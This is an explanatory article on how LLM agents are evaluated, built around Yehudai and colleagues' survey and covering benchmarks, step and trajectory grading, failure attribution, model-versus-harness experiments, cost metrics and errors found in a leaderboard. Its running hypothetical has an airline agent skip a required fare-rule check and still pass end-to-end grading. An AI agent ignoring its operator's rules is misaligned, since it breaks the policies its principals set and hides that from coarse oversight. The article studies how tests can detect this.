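# Yehudai et al.'s survey of LLM-agent evaluation and the gaps it identified

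## What did the survey review, and what did it find missing?

*Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025) mapped how researchers test agents built on large language models (LLMs) and listed what the tests lacked. An LLM takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it can act over many steps. It reads a request, calls a tool such as a database query or a web browser, reads the result, and repeats until it finishes or is stopped. Companies use agents to fix software, search the web and deal with customers. Tests designed for chatbots fit agents badly, because agents change things as they work and an early mistake can spoil every later step.

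Suppose an airline uses an agent to change bookings, and a customer asks to move a flight from Tuesday to Thursday. The agent's instructions require it to check the ticket's fare class before changing anything, because the cheapest tickets do not allow changes. The agent finds a free seat on Thursday and writes the new flight into the database without checking the fare class. The ticket happens to be flexible, so the database ends up exactly as it would have after a proper check.

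The software around the model is the harness, which some authors call a scaffold. It builds the model's prompts, runs its tool calls, stores its memory and controls when the model stops. The airline's harness gives the model the rules and carries out the write to the database. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, and its trajectory is the recorded sequence of model outputs, tool calls and results. The airline agent's trajectory contains a booking search, a seat search and a write, but no fare lookup. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an environment to act in and a rule for scoring. The airline agent would pass a benchmark that consisted of customer requests, a copy of the booking system and the expected final state of the database.

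The benchmark τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, in which a second language model plays the customer. According to Yehudai and colleagues, the agent receives the company's policy with its instructions, and each task comes with the expected database write and the information the customer should get. A grader that checks only the database write and the information given to the customer can't detect that the agent skipped a lookup.

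### Authors, versions and method

Five of the survey's eight authors work at IBM Research and the other three at Yale. Asaf Yehudai, one of the five at IBM, is also at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The first version (hereafter the 2025 version) is dated 20 March 2025. The revision, *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026), was published in July 2026 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

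According to an appendix in the 2026 version, the authors searched Google Scholar, the ACL Anthology, HuggingFace Papers and arXiv for phrases such as "agent benchmark" and "tool use evaluation". They then followed citations to and from the most cited papers. They kept papers that introduced a benchmark, an evaluation framework or a significant method for assessing agents. They excluded papers that only proposed a new agent design and papers that tested language models on static, non-interactive questions. They favoured papers accepted at leading conferences but also included influential preprints. Then they showed the selection to specialists in each area, including the creators of leading benchmarks.

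This procedure is sensible for a field that moves so fast, but nobody could repeat it exactly, because the appendix doesn't give the number of papers found or rejected, or a closing date for the search. The benchmark creators who were consulted know their area best, but they also have an interest in seeing their own work covered. The survey also makes exceptions to its exclusion rule. For example, the planning section includes HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, on the grounds that researchers have adapted it for agents.

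Both versions of the survey claim to be the "first comprehensive survey" of how to evaluate agents. The claim is fair for a survey devoted to agent evaluation alone, but too strong if it means that nobody had surveyed the topic, because earlier surveys had covered it as part of a larger subject. *A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents* (2023) had a section on evaluation, which divided the methods into subjective ones, where people score an agent's output or try to tell it from a human's, and objective ones. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023) proposed judging agents on utility, sociability, values and the ability to keep evolving. Under those headings it recommended attention to efficiency and harmlessness, both close to things that Yehudai and colleagues would list as neglected two years later. *A Survey of Useful LLM Evaluation* (Peng,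 Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gave one of its two parts to agents, with sections on planning, applications and benchmarks. By the time of the 2026 version there were also direct rivals, including *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which sorts benchmarks by the agent's environment and its internal capabilities.

### What the survey covers

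The survey starts with four capabilities that agents in any field need, including planning and tool use. Yehudai and colleagues report that models tested on PlanBench did well at short-term tactics but struggled with long-horizon strategy, and that LLM agents trailed classical planning software on AutoPlanBench's everyday scenarios. Tool use involves recognizing that a request calls for a function, choosing the function, filling in its parameters from the conversation, running it, and turning the result into a reply. Early tool-use benchmarks tested single calls with every parameter spelled out. Later ones are closer to real work. NESTFUL, for instance, feeds the output of one call into the next.

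For some time, there was no dedicated test of self-reflection, the ability to improve after feedback. Researchers took existing reasoning tasks, gave the model feedback and checked whether its final answer improved. Yehudai et al. find this approach coarse and "potentially ill-defined", since the improvement may come from the prompt's wording. A later benchmark, LLF-Bench, can randomise the wording of instructions and feedback to guard against overfitting. One memory benchmark has the agent switch between several tasks in a single long conversation. Models that can handle one task at a time struggle when tasks are interleaved, and a model with a short context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) plus a separate memory system can match or beat a model with a longer window.

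The survey then reviews benchmarks for four applications. Web agents navigate sites and fill in forms. Software agents repair code. The science benchmarks cover proposing research ideas, designing experiments, writing the code to run them and reviewing papers. Conversational agents serve customers under a company's rules, as in the airline case. ABCD, an early dataset for these agents, contains more than 10,000 conversations covering 55 kinds of customer request, each requiring its own sequence of actions.

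The survey then turns to generalist agents, which have to combine these skills. GAIA has 466 human-written questions that may require browsing, reasoning and several tools. TheAgentCompany simulates a small software firm in which the agent browses internal sites, runs programs and writes to colleagues. Finally, the survey covers developer frameworks such as LangSmith and Langfuse. Developers use these while building an agent to record what it does and to write their own test scenarios, whereas benchmarks compare finished systems on fixed tasks.

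The 2026 version adds a comparison of eight well-known benchmarks by the origin of their data, their environment, the interface through which the agent acts, their scoring rule, and whether they include safety constraints. In a static environment, such as the original Mind2Web, the agent sees a recorded web page and predicts the next action, but the action has no effect. Static environments are cheap to run at scale, but they hide the most common way agents fail, in which one error leads to another. Yehudai and colleagues therefore want benchmarks to move to dynamic environments, where the agent's actions change what it sees next.

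### How benchmarks turn a run into a score

SWE-bench takes its tasks from real problem reports on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Its grader runs unit tests, short programs that check whether the repaired code behaves as it should. τ-bench and AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, use state match, which compares the database the agent leaves behind with the expected one. GAIA uses answer match, which checks a short reply against a reference answer. Mind2Web uses action match, which compares the agent's predicted action with the recorded one.

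State match would pass the airline agent, and so would answer match if the agent tells the customer the right new flight. Action match would catch the missing fare lookup if the reference sequence contained one, but it would also fail an agent that reached the same result by another legitimate route. Unit tests catch only the errors someone thought to test for. The authors think a pass or fail result alone doesn't show how far an agent got.

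Yehudai et al. see two trends, one of which is toward realism. Web benchmarks went from toy pages with a few buttons to WebArena's working imitations of real sites, and software benchmarks went from short programming puzzles to whole code repositories. Interest is also growing in long tasks that normally take a highly trained person. The trend has gone further since. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a September 2026 benchmark built on private code licensed from companies, with solutions that are not on the public internet. The best of eight combinations of model and harness resolved 38.8%. The exact figure deserves little weight because the benchmark has only ten tasks and a company runs it.

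The other trend is towards "live" benchmarks, which their makers keep revising. SWE-bench has a Lite edition with 300 bug-fixing issues and a Verified edition restricted to clearly described issues with sound tests. Another edition, SWE-bench+, addresses leaked solutions and weak tests, and one called Pro is harder. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use, started with single calls and covered multi-turn conversations by its third version. Makers revise a benchmark because agents have outgrown it, because somebody has found faults in it, or because the technology has changed. Scores from different editions of a benchmark are therefore not comparable.

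SWE-bench shows how quickly this happens. Zhu and colleagues report that the best model in the original paper, Claude 2 with a simple retrieval aid, solved 1.96% of the issues. In the 2026 version of their survey, Yehudai and colleagues put the top scores on SWE-bench Verified at about 80% and consider it close to saturated, meaning that the best agents all score near the top and the test no longer separates them. The increase is large, but it isn't a clean measure of progress in models, because the two figures come from different sets of issues and the later agents had far better harnesses than Claude 2 did.

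The survey's own figures lagged behind rising benchmark scores. Its 2026 body text puts the best results on SWE-bench Pro below 25%, while its appendix gives about 46%. The authors probably updated the appendix late and left the body unchanged. For WebArena, the appendix gives 74.3% as of 19 April 2026, from a February submission, and the authors see room for improvement there. None of these figures is more recent than spring. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a newer pair of models on 9 November, with improvements in coding among other things, so anyone choosing a benchmark at the end of 2026 can expect the top scores to have changed again.

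### The gaps

The survey's list of gaps has lasted better than its descriptions of individual benchmarks, which date quickly. The 2025 version lists four gaps under the heading "Emergent Directions".

The first gap Yehudai et al. identify is a lack of granularity. Many benchmarks rely on "coarse-grained, end-to-end success metrics", which give an overall impression but do little to diagnose a particular failure. These metrics mark only the final result as a pass or fail, so they don't capture choices the agent made along the way, such as which tool to call. The authors call for standard measures of each step in the agent's trajectory.

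Yehudai et al. repeat an earlier complaint by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues that evaluations reward accuracy and overlook cost. If only accuracy counts, developers have a reason to build agents that perform well but are too expensive to use. Yehudai et al. want cost to become a core metric, covering tokens (the units of text for which model providers charge), fees for other services, running time and overall resource use.

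Agent evaluation is hard to scale because people write and label most test data by hand, which is expensive, and the data go out of date. Yehudai et al. suggest generating tasks automatically and having a judge model (a language model or an agent built on one) grade agents' work.

The last gap is in safety and compliance. Yehudai et al. find too little testing for resistance to hostile inputs, bias, and policy compliance, which means keeping to the rules an organisation sets for the agent while doing the task. They credit AgentHarm and ST-WebAgentBench as early efforts and ask for realistic tests, especially where several agents interact and new risks may arise. The airline agent is an example of both this gap and the one about granularity, because it broke a rule and the end-to-end score doesn't show it.

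The 2026 version keeps all four gaps, slightly reworded, and adds a fifth. Yehudai and colleagues now argue that most benchmarks "conflate two distinct evaluation targets", the model's abilities and the harness's design. When a new agent beats an old one, the score alone does not show whether the improvement came from the model or the harness. They propose experiments that change one while holding the other fixed, and mention two projects, Harbor and Exgentic, that have begun to standardise such comparisons. The revision also adds that developer frameworks still cannot trace a difference in outcomes to a particular step, and that they ignore the cost of evaluation, which adds up when an expensive judge model reads thousands of runs.

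The list of gaps is a qualitative judgement by people who have read widely. The authors do not rank the gaps, measure their size, or set a standard for telling when one has closed. They acknowledge in their limitations section that identifying gaps involves "a degree of foresight and interpretation". An early review, *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), praised the survey for setting out a clear research agenda, and the list seems best read as an agenda rather than a set of findings.

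A later count supports the survey's complaint that too few benchmarks evaluate agents in fine detail. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) collected 44 agent benchmarks released between February 2023 and February 2026 and sorted them by whether they grade each turn, certain milestones, or only the run as a whole. It called the scarcity of fine-grained benchmarks "severe". The collection is small, admittedly incomplete, and leaves out safety benchmarks.

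Another survey offers a check on this list. Mohammadi, Li and colleagues at SAP Labs, the research arm of a business software company, wrote *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025) a few months after the 2025 version of Yehudai et al.'s survey. They organise the field by what to evaluate and how to evaluate it, and propose four directions for research: evaluation that covers several qualities at once, more realistic settings, automated and scalable techniques, and protocols with limits on time and cost. They also describe business requirements that benchmarks rarely test: an agent should see only the data its user may see, succeed every time, hold up over long periods of work, and obey company policy and the law. They warn that an agent can count as correct on a traditional benchmark and still fail in production because it broke a rule.

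Mohammadi and colleagues' survey agrees most closely with Yehudai and colleagues' on automation, where both recommend synthetic data and judge models, and on compliance. The two overlap less on cost. Mohammadi and colleagues include an agent's running cost among the things to measure, but their proposal for future work concerns the expense of testing, whereas the 2025 list from Yehudai and colleagues concerns the expense of the agent. Mohammadi and colleagues note that success rates give limited insight into failures and describe several finer measures, but their four future directions include neither step-level evaluation nor separating the model from the harness. Their agreement is also not independent, since they had read the 2025 version of the Yehudai survey and cite it when they argue that the literature neglects business needs. Their support is most useful on access rights and compliance,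 where they add detailed requirements from business software that Yehudai and colleagues had only outlined.

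## Can a test show where and why an agent failed?

Two agents can fail the same task for different reasons. One might pick the wrong tool at the start, while the other makes no mistake until it misreads the last result. Both score zero on end-to-end success, so a developer who wants to fix an agent has to examine the steps of the run. Yehudai and colleagues describe three levels at which developer frameworks grade an agent: the final response, single steps, and the whole trajectory.

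Grading the final response is the cheapest method. A judge model scores the agent's last message on criteria such as politeness. This works well for monitoring many runs or checking that an update hasn't made an agent worse. The airline agent would pass because it gives the customer the correct new flight.

### Grading single steps

Stepwise grading scores each model output or tool call separately. Software can check whether the agent chose a suitable tool, whether the parameters fit the expected format, and whether the tool's output was usable. A judge model or a small classifier can rate other qualities, such as whether the step followed instructions. Arize Phoenix, one of the frameworks in the survey, has separate grading templates for steps such as planning and retrieval.

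The airline agent does well here too, because its booking search, seat search and write all use the right tools with valid parameters. Its mistake was skipping the fare lookup, which leaves no step to grade. A judge model could still fault the write, but only if it were given the fare rule and the earlier steps.

Yehudai and colleagues object more generally that stepwise grading treats each action in isolation, although steps depend on one another. One reply is to measure progress. Galileo, another framework, has a metric called action advancement, which rates whether a step moves the agent toward the user's goal. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses a score of this type to find where a failed run went wrong. It picks the step with the lowest score, which is where the running total drops most steeply.

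Progress measures depend heavily on how the developer defines the goal. If the goal is to move the customer to Thursday, the airline agent's write counts as the most useful step in the run. The measure would detect the violation only if the goal included following the fare rule.

### Milestones and reference paths

Milestones are a compromise between grading every step and grading only the end. A benchmark's designers list events that must occur in any good run, and the grader checks the trajectory for them. In *ToolSandbox* (2024), a tool-use benchmark with 1,032 test cases, the milestones form a directed acyclic graph, so some must come before others while the rest can come in any order. In one task, a contact lookup and another required event can happen in either order, but both must happen before the agent sends a message. ToolSandbox also has "minefields", events that must not occur.

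The airline agent would fail a test with a milestone that requires it to check the fare before writing to the database. The test would still let the agent search for seats before or after checking the fare.

*WebCanvas* (2024) applies the same idea to live websites and calls the required steps key nodes. Because page layouts change, it identifies most key nodes by the web address the agent reaches rather than the button it clicks. But an agent could still get credit for opening a page of fare rules that it then ignores. Whoever sets the milestones also has to know which events are necessary. If the list includes an unnecessary event, the grader will fail a good run that skips it.

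Trajectory grading scores the whole sequence of an agent's actions. In the reference-based version, a developer specifies the expected sequence, or path, and software compares the agent's path with it. LangSmith, Google's Vertex AI and LangChain's AgentEvals support several matching rules. Suppose the airline's reference path is booking search, fare lookup, seat search, then write. On a plain reading of each rule, the airline agent would score as follows.

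| Matching rule | Requirement | Airline agent |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The same calls in the same order | Fails |
| Unordered | The same calls in any order | Fails |
| Partial | None; the score is the share of expected calls made | 3 out of 4 |
| Subset (agent's calls within the reference) | No calls outside the reference | Passes |
| Subset (reference within the agent's calls) | Every expected call, with extras allowed | Fails |

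When a developer uses the subset rule to stop an agent from calling tools it doesn't need, the rule can't detect a needed call that the agent omitted.

Like action match, a reference path can penalise a legitimate route. An agent that checked the fare after finding a seat, but before the write, would fail exact matching even though it obeyed the rule. Unordered matching fixes this but would still fail an agent that found the fare class with a different tool. Yehudai and colleagues add that writing reference paths by hand is often infeasible.

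Reference-free grading avoids this work. A judge model reads the trajectory and rates qualities such as coherence and efficiency, so it can accept any sensible route. It might detect the missing fare lookup if it had the airline's rules, or it might rate the run highly for being short. This kind of grading is less reliable because it depends entirely on the judge model. For a fixed company rule like the airline's, a milestone seems the best option, because it tests for the required event without restricting the rest of the path.

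Most benchmarks grade only the end of a run. Of the 44 in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, 30 do this, ten grade milestones (including ToolSandbox and WebCanvas), and four grade every turn. This is largely because grading the steps along the way takes so much work. Runs can exceed a hundred steps, and a person may need a couple of hours just to understand how a task is set up.

The same researchers tried a signal that is easier to obtain, the agent's uncertainty about its own actions. They ran GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 on two parts of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and tested whether average uncertainty over a run predicted failure. The scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.69, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. They couldn't test whether high uncertainty identified the step where the agent went wrong, because τ²-bench doesn't label individual turns. Even with labels, high uncertainty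 would be hard to interpret, since an agent may be uncertain because it doesn't know what to do or because several actions would be equally good.

### Finding the step that caused the failure

A step can be wrong without causing the failure. An agent may recover from an early mistake and make a fatal one later. A false claim from step 5 may also reappear at step 12 and look just as wrong there.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the cause of a failed run as its earliest decisive error. A mistaken action is a decisive error if the run would succeed once that action was replaced with a correct one, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones allowed to adjust.

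By this definition, the airline run has no decisive error because it succeeded. Methods that start from failed runs will therefore miss cases where an agent broke a rule but still reached the correct result.

The team's dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm generated 126 of these systems, and their logs have at most ten steps. Developers designed the other system, Magentic-One, by hand, and its logs have up to 130 steps. Three experts labelled the decisive errors, each spending between 23 and 31 hours. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. The labels are thus expert opinions, based on reading the logs, about what would have happened if an error had been corrected.

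The team then had GPT-4o look for the decisive error in three ways. It read the whole log at once, went through it step by step and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose the half that seemed to contain the error. Reading the whole log was best for identifying the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Going step by step was best for identifying the step, but its 14.2% accuracy was only slightly better than the roughly 12% expected from random guessing. On the longest logs, accuracy fell to nearly zero for all three methods.

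Requiring the exact step is a strict standard, since a developer may only need to know where to start reading. On Magentic-One's logs, the whole-log method came within five steps of the error 43.1% of the time. All three methods identified the agent that made the decisive error most often overall. The methods seem more useful for finding the weak part of a system over many runs than for explaining any one run.

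Later methods do better. *FALAT* (2026), which guides its search using the dependencies between steps, found the exact step in 46.0% of failures in algorithm-generated systems and 29.1% in hand-crafted ones. The best model without this guidance, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 38.8% and 18.9%. Stronger models have appeared since, so these figures may understate what is possible at the end of 2026.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the type of failure. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program on labelled failures to rank the steps of a run by their wording and pick the one most likely to have caused the failure. It found the exact step in 90.86% of 6,257 runs where researchers had planted an error, but in only 27.06% of 218 natural failures from a dataset called TraceElephant. Length explains part of the difference, since the runs with planted errors have about six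 candidate steps each and TraceElephant's have about 27. Planted errors may also leave recognisable traces in the text, because the program still found 86.75% of them after the researchers masked the content words.

The program also transferred badly to agent frameworks that it hadn't seen in training. When Duan and colleagues tested it on these, it found 49.03% of the planted errors, slightly fewer than it would have found by always choosing the last step. On another set of 126 natural failures, the program's top three candidates included the right step 77.78% of the time, so a developer could use them as a short list to check.

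RecordRoute also classifies the error, which partly explains why a run failed. When it classified the error using only the text of the selected step, it correctly identified the agent, the step and the type of error in 77.47% of the runs with planted errors. When it used the whole log, it did so in 69.28%, probably because the log mixes the error with its consequences. Duan and colleagues did not test this classification on natural failures.

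More training data would help, but labels for single steps are costly and, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), often ambiguous. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the decisive steps in failed runs did not stand out clearly from the rest in a language model's internal representations. They had to train another model on those representations to bring out the difference.

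### Is the model or the harness to blame?

A developer who has found the faulty step may still not know what caused it. The airline's model may have failed to apply the fare rule, or the harness may have dropped the rule from the prompt as the conversation grew longer. The sequence of tool calls would look the same either way. The survey lists this as its fifth gap and proposes varying the model and the harness independently as a remedy.

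Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *When Agents Fail*. (Shao Zhang, the lead author, is not the Shaokun Zhang who led the Who&When study.) They paired each of four harnesses (OpenCode, Codex CLI, Pi CLI and DeepAgents) with each of four models on six benchmarks and made four attempts at each task. One model couldn't handle images, so it ran on only four benchmarks. They kept tasks, tool permissions and resource limits the same for every combination. Including two fixed systems for comparison and some extra stress tests, the experiment produced 52,168 trajectories.

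The researchers separate solving a task from finishing properly. A run is clean if it stops normally and leaves a result the grader can score, whether or not that result is correct. The Valid Completion Rate (VCR) is the share of all attempted runs that are clean. The joint score is the average task score, from 0 to 1, across all attempted runs, with any run that isn't clean counted as 0.

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts. Eight end cleanly, and five of those solve the task. One of the remaining two attempts solves the task but then crashes. The ordinary success rate is 60%, VCR is 80% and the joint score is 50%. The choice of score can change a ranking. On SWE-bench-45, MiniMax M3 had a slightly higher ordinary score with DeepAgents (31.11) than with Codex CLI (30.56). Its joint score was 25.56 with DeepAgents and still 30.56 with Codex CLI.

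The best harness depended on the model and the benchmark. The table shows average success rates (%) for two of the harnesses on two of the benchmarks. SWE-bench-45 is the 45 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that should take an experienced developer at least an hour. LOCA-Bench has 75 tasks that involve planning over a very long context.

| Model | SWE-bench-45, OpenCode | SWE-bench-45, Codex CLI | LOCA-Bench, OpenCode | LOCA-Bench, Codex CLI |
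|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 32.22 | 36.11 | 31.00 | 50.67 |
| MiniMax M3 | 62.78 | 30.56 | 21.00 | 87.00 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 48.89 | 10.56 | 27.67 | 54.00 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 22.22 | 26.67 | 21.00 | 36.33 |

On SWE-bench-45, MiniMax beats DeepSeek by about 31 points with OpenCode but loses by almost 6 with Codex CLI, so their order on a single-harness leaderboard would depend on which harness its makers picked. The harness's effect also depends on the benchmark. MiniMax scores twice as high with OpenCode as with Codex CLI on SWE-bench-45, but only about a quarter as high on LOCA-Bench.

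Zhang and colleagues rank the four harnesses overall by dividing each one's joint score by the best joint score among the four for the same model and benchmark, then averaging the results. OpenCode came first with 87.48 out of 100, and it stayed first when they left out any one model or benchmark. The lower ranks were less stable. Qwen did best with Codex CLI, so OpenCode isn't the best choice for every model.

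A high VCR doesn't mean that the agent did good work. On ClawMark, which simulates office work over several days, every run of Kimi with Codex CLI was clean, but the average score was only 11.96. With DeepAgents, 53.25% of Kimi's runs were clean and the average score was 58.65. Kimi also scored about 12 with Pi CLI. In 40.5% of those runs, the model's reasoning included a planned action, but the response contained neither an action nor any visible text. This never happened with DeepAgents or OpenCode. The missing actions account for little of the difference in scores, though, because the affected Pi CLI runs scored less than 1.3 points below the other Pi CLI runs.

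Token use is also hard to interpret without the scores. Token Load is the average number of tokens per attempt, including failed attempts, while tokens per success is the total divided by the number of successes. A low Token Load can mean that an agent is efficient or that it gave up early. Kimi's ClawMark runs with Codex CLI and Pi CLI used few tokens but also scored low. The average can also depend mostly on a few runs. When Qwen worked on SWE-bench-45 with Pi CLI, the 5% of runs that used the most tokens accounted for about 83% of the total.

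A crossed comparison keeps everything else the same, so it can show that changing the harness affected the result. It can also show that a model and harness do better or worse together than their separate averages would suggest. Zhang and colleagues measure this by taking the pairing's VCR, subtracting the averages for its model and its harness, and adding back the overall average. Kimi with Codex CLI came out 17.6 points below expectation on SWE-bench-45 and 14.4 points above it on LOCA-Bench. These large differences don't show up in the overall figure of 0.1 points across all six benchmarks.

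A crossed comparison of models and harnesses can't divide a score into a share for each, because the model's effect depends on the harness. Replacing DeepSeek with MiniMax on SWE-bench-45 raises the score by 31 points with one harness and lowers it by 6 with another. The comparison also can't show which part of a harness made the difference, because the researchers swapped each harness's prompts, memory management and retry rules as a package. They suggest testing the components separately. A scoring error that affects one harness more than another will also look like a difference between the harnesses.

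The airline could use a crossed test to find out whether its agent skips the fare lookup with every harness or only with its own. If it skips the lookup only with its own harness, a developer would still have to read the prompts to see whether they include the fare rule.

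## What does an agent cost to run, and can its testing be automated?

Yehudai and colleagues repeat a complaint about cost from *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. A developer can raise an agent's score by letting it try a task several times or by switching to a larger model, and a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy alone shows the higher score but not the added cost.

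### Cost per success and the cost-accuracy frontier

Cost per success is the total cost of all runs, including failures, divided by the number of successes. Suppose agent A succeeds on 80% of tasks at $0.50 a run, and agent B succeeds on 84% at $2.00 a run. A costs $0.63 per success and B costs $2.38.

These averages don't show how much each of B's extra successes costs. On 100 tasks, A costs $50 and succeeds 80 times, while B costs $200 and succeeds 84 times. The extra $150 buys four more successes, at $37.50 each. B is worth the money only if a failure costs the company more than $37.50. An airline whose staff can fix a failed booking change for $10 should choose A.

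Cost per success can also make a weak agent look good. An agent that solves 10% of tasks at a cent a run costs only $0.10 per success, but few companies could use it. The cost-accuracy frontier avoids this problem by keeping cost and accuracy separate. An agent is on the frontier if no other agent, or mix of agents, is at least as accurate for less money. Mixes count because a company can split its tasks between agents. Sending half the tasks to A and half to B would give 82% accuracy at an average cost of $1.25. An agent C with 81% accuracy at $1.50 would be off the frontier, even though A is less accurate than C and B is more expensive.

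### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) applied these ideas on a large scale in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL). They made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a reported cost of about $40,000.

The most expensive model was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the cheapest, was on it for seven, but that doesn't always make it useful. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it was on the frontier with 1.5% accuracy at a total cost of $0.12. The harness also mattered. On Online Mind2Web, which uses live websites, GPT-5 with one harness scored 42.3% for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with another scored 40.0% for $1,577.

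With more reasoning effort, accuracy fell or stayed the same in 21 of 36 comparisons, a slightly weaker result than the abstract's claim that accuracy fell in most cases. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified with or without extra reasoning. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research from its code, extra reasoning lowered the same model's score from 51.1% to 42.2%, a difference of four tasks out of 45. The team could afford only one run of most combinations, so some of these drops may be due to chance, but the results do show that paying for more reasoning does not guarantee a better score.

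Dollar costs also go out of date. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for one of the eight benchmarks it ran on when measured in dollars, but for three when measured in tokens. If a leaderboard publishes token counts, readers can recalculate costs at current prices. Running time was harder to measure. Kapoor and colleagues ran many tasks in parallel, and delays from providers' rate limits made the timings unrepresentative of normal use.

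HAL's comparisons of particular models are now mostly out of date. According to Princeton University's *HAL* home page, the team has paused adding new models so it can work on measuring reliability. The page also shows how quickly results can improve. The best CORE-Bench Hard result in the 2025 paper was 51.1% for $412.42, and Claude Opus 4.5 with the Claude Code harness later scored 77.8% for $87.16.

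### Errors in HAL's costs and scores

Some of HAL's figures were wrong. Liu recalculated costs and scores from the published logs, without running any agents, in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (November 2026).

The cost error came from how HAL logs requests to a model. When a request passes through an intermediate program, the log contains two entries for it, each with the full token count, and HAL added up both. Of the 134 runs with logs that Liu checked, 70 had exactly double the correct token count and 46 had the correct count. Overall, the reported costs were 36.5% too high.

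Because HAL doubled only some costs, a reader can't tell which cost differences between agents are real. HAL's airline leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, lists Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98 with extra reasoning and $69.78 without. Liu found that the first figure should be $74.99. If the second is correct, extra reasoning added about 7% to the cost, whereas the leaderboard shows the cost more than doubling. The largest differences are more reliable. Even if HAL doubled only the higher of the two Online Mind2Web costs, the corrected figure would still be more than four times the lower one.

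The $40,000 total is probably too high as well. The costs in the paper's result tables add up to about $36,700, which suggests that the total comes from the same faulty records. If the 36.5% error applied throughout, the true figure would be about $29,000. This estimate is rough because Liu checked logs from only five of the nine benchmarks. The paper also doesn't explain how the team calculated the total, which wouldn't have this error if it came from the providers' bills.

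A second error affected accuracy. On τ-bench, the grader runs only when the agent hands the customer to a human or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. HAL's general-purpose harness, Generalist, often sent a closing message and quit before either happened, so the grader never ran and HAL recorded a failure. HAL graded 98% of runs with Tool-Calling, a harness written for this benchmark, but only 51% of runs with Generalist.

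Liu graded the missing runs by τ-bench's own rule on the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. Generalist's average accuracy across nine models rose from 30% to 43%, tying Tool-Calling, which had led by 13 points. Generalist still trailed with seven of the nine models. Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, because the correct outcome leaves the database unchanged. On tasks that require a change, Generalist's accuracy rose from 28% to 33%, and every run that newly passed contained the required change.

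After the correction, this benchmark no longer provides evidence that a general-purpose harness is much less accurate than a task-specific one. HAL's other evidence comes from two benchmarks that Liu didn't regrade. Task-specific harnesses won 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on the short version of SWE-bench Verified.

A third error makes step-level evaluation unreliable. The grader carries out the reference solution to find the correct final state of the database, and HAL saved those actions as if the agent had taken them. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. If the reference solution for the Tuesday-to-Thursday booking included a fare lookup, an affected record would show the lookup even if the agent had skipped it.

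Liu reported the three problems on 3 September 2026, and the maintainers reproduced all of them. In leaderboard notes dated 5 October, they warned that some costs are too high by varying amounts, described Generalist's airline scores as a lower bound, and told users to remove the reference actions from the records. They had not recalculated the costs or corrected the archived records by early November.

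Simple checks would have exposed these errors. Liu recommends publishing the share of runs that reached the grader, along with the ratio of total logged tokens to those left after removing duplicates. Reporting a result as "30% accuracy, 51% graded" would have warned readers. Liu also recommends reporting the grader's version with each score, because regrading old runs with new software can produce badly wrong scores. In one τ²-bench case, the software misidentified the type of agent that had produced four files and rebuilt the test without the customer's tools. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the software still reported them as normal results.

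### Generating test cases

IntellAgent, a 2025 system, is one attempt at the automatic test generation that Yehudai and colleagues recommend. It generates tests from a company's policy documents and its database schema, which describes the database's tables and fields.

For the airline, a generator of this kind could start with one rule, such as the ban on changing the cheapest tickets. It would use the schema to invent a customer with such a ticket, and a language model would write the customer's request and play the role. The rule determines the expected result, an unchanged booking. The generator could then create a second test by switching the ticket to a flexible fare, which the agent should change.

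This pair of tests would catch the agent that skips the fare lookup, even with a grader that checks only the final database, because the agent would pass with the flexible ticket and fail with the cheap one. Generated tests can partly make up for the weakness of end-to-end grading because they make it easy to test the same rule under different conditions. But if the generator gets the policy wrong, it can produce a wrong expected result and fail a good agent.

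τ²-bench reduces this danger by building tasks from parts that software can check. Its telecom tasks also give the simulated customer tools. Suppose one part switches off the mobile data on a customer's phone and another uses up the customer's data allowance. Each part needs a way to create the fault, a known repair and a check that the repair worked. A task that combines both faults is harder for the agent but no harder to grade, since software runs both checks. Ten such parts would give 45 possible pairs and 120 sets of three, although the designers would have to exclude combinations where one repair undoes another. The method can't test for faults that nobody has written a part for.

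According to Yehudai and colleagues, IntellAgent's developers found a high correlation between agents' results on their generated tests and on τ-bench. Agents that do well on one therefore tend to do well on the other, which supports using generated tests for a first ranking. The scores themselves could still differ. If three agents scored 40%, 60% and 80% on τ-bench and 20%, 40% and 60% on the generated tests, the correlation would be perfect even though each agent scored 20 points lower on the generated tests.

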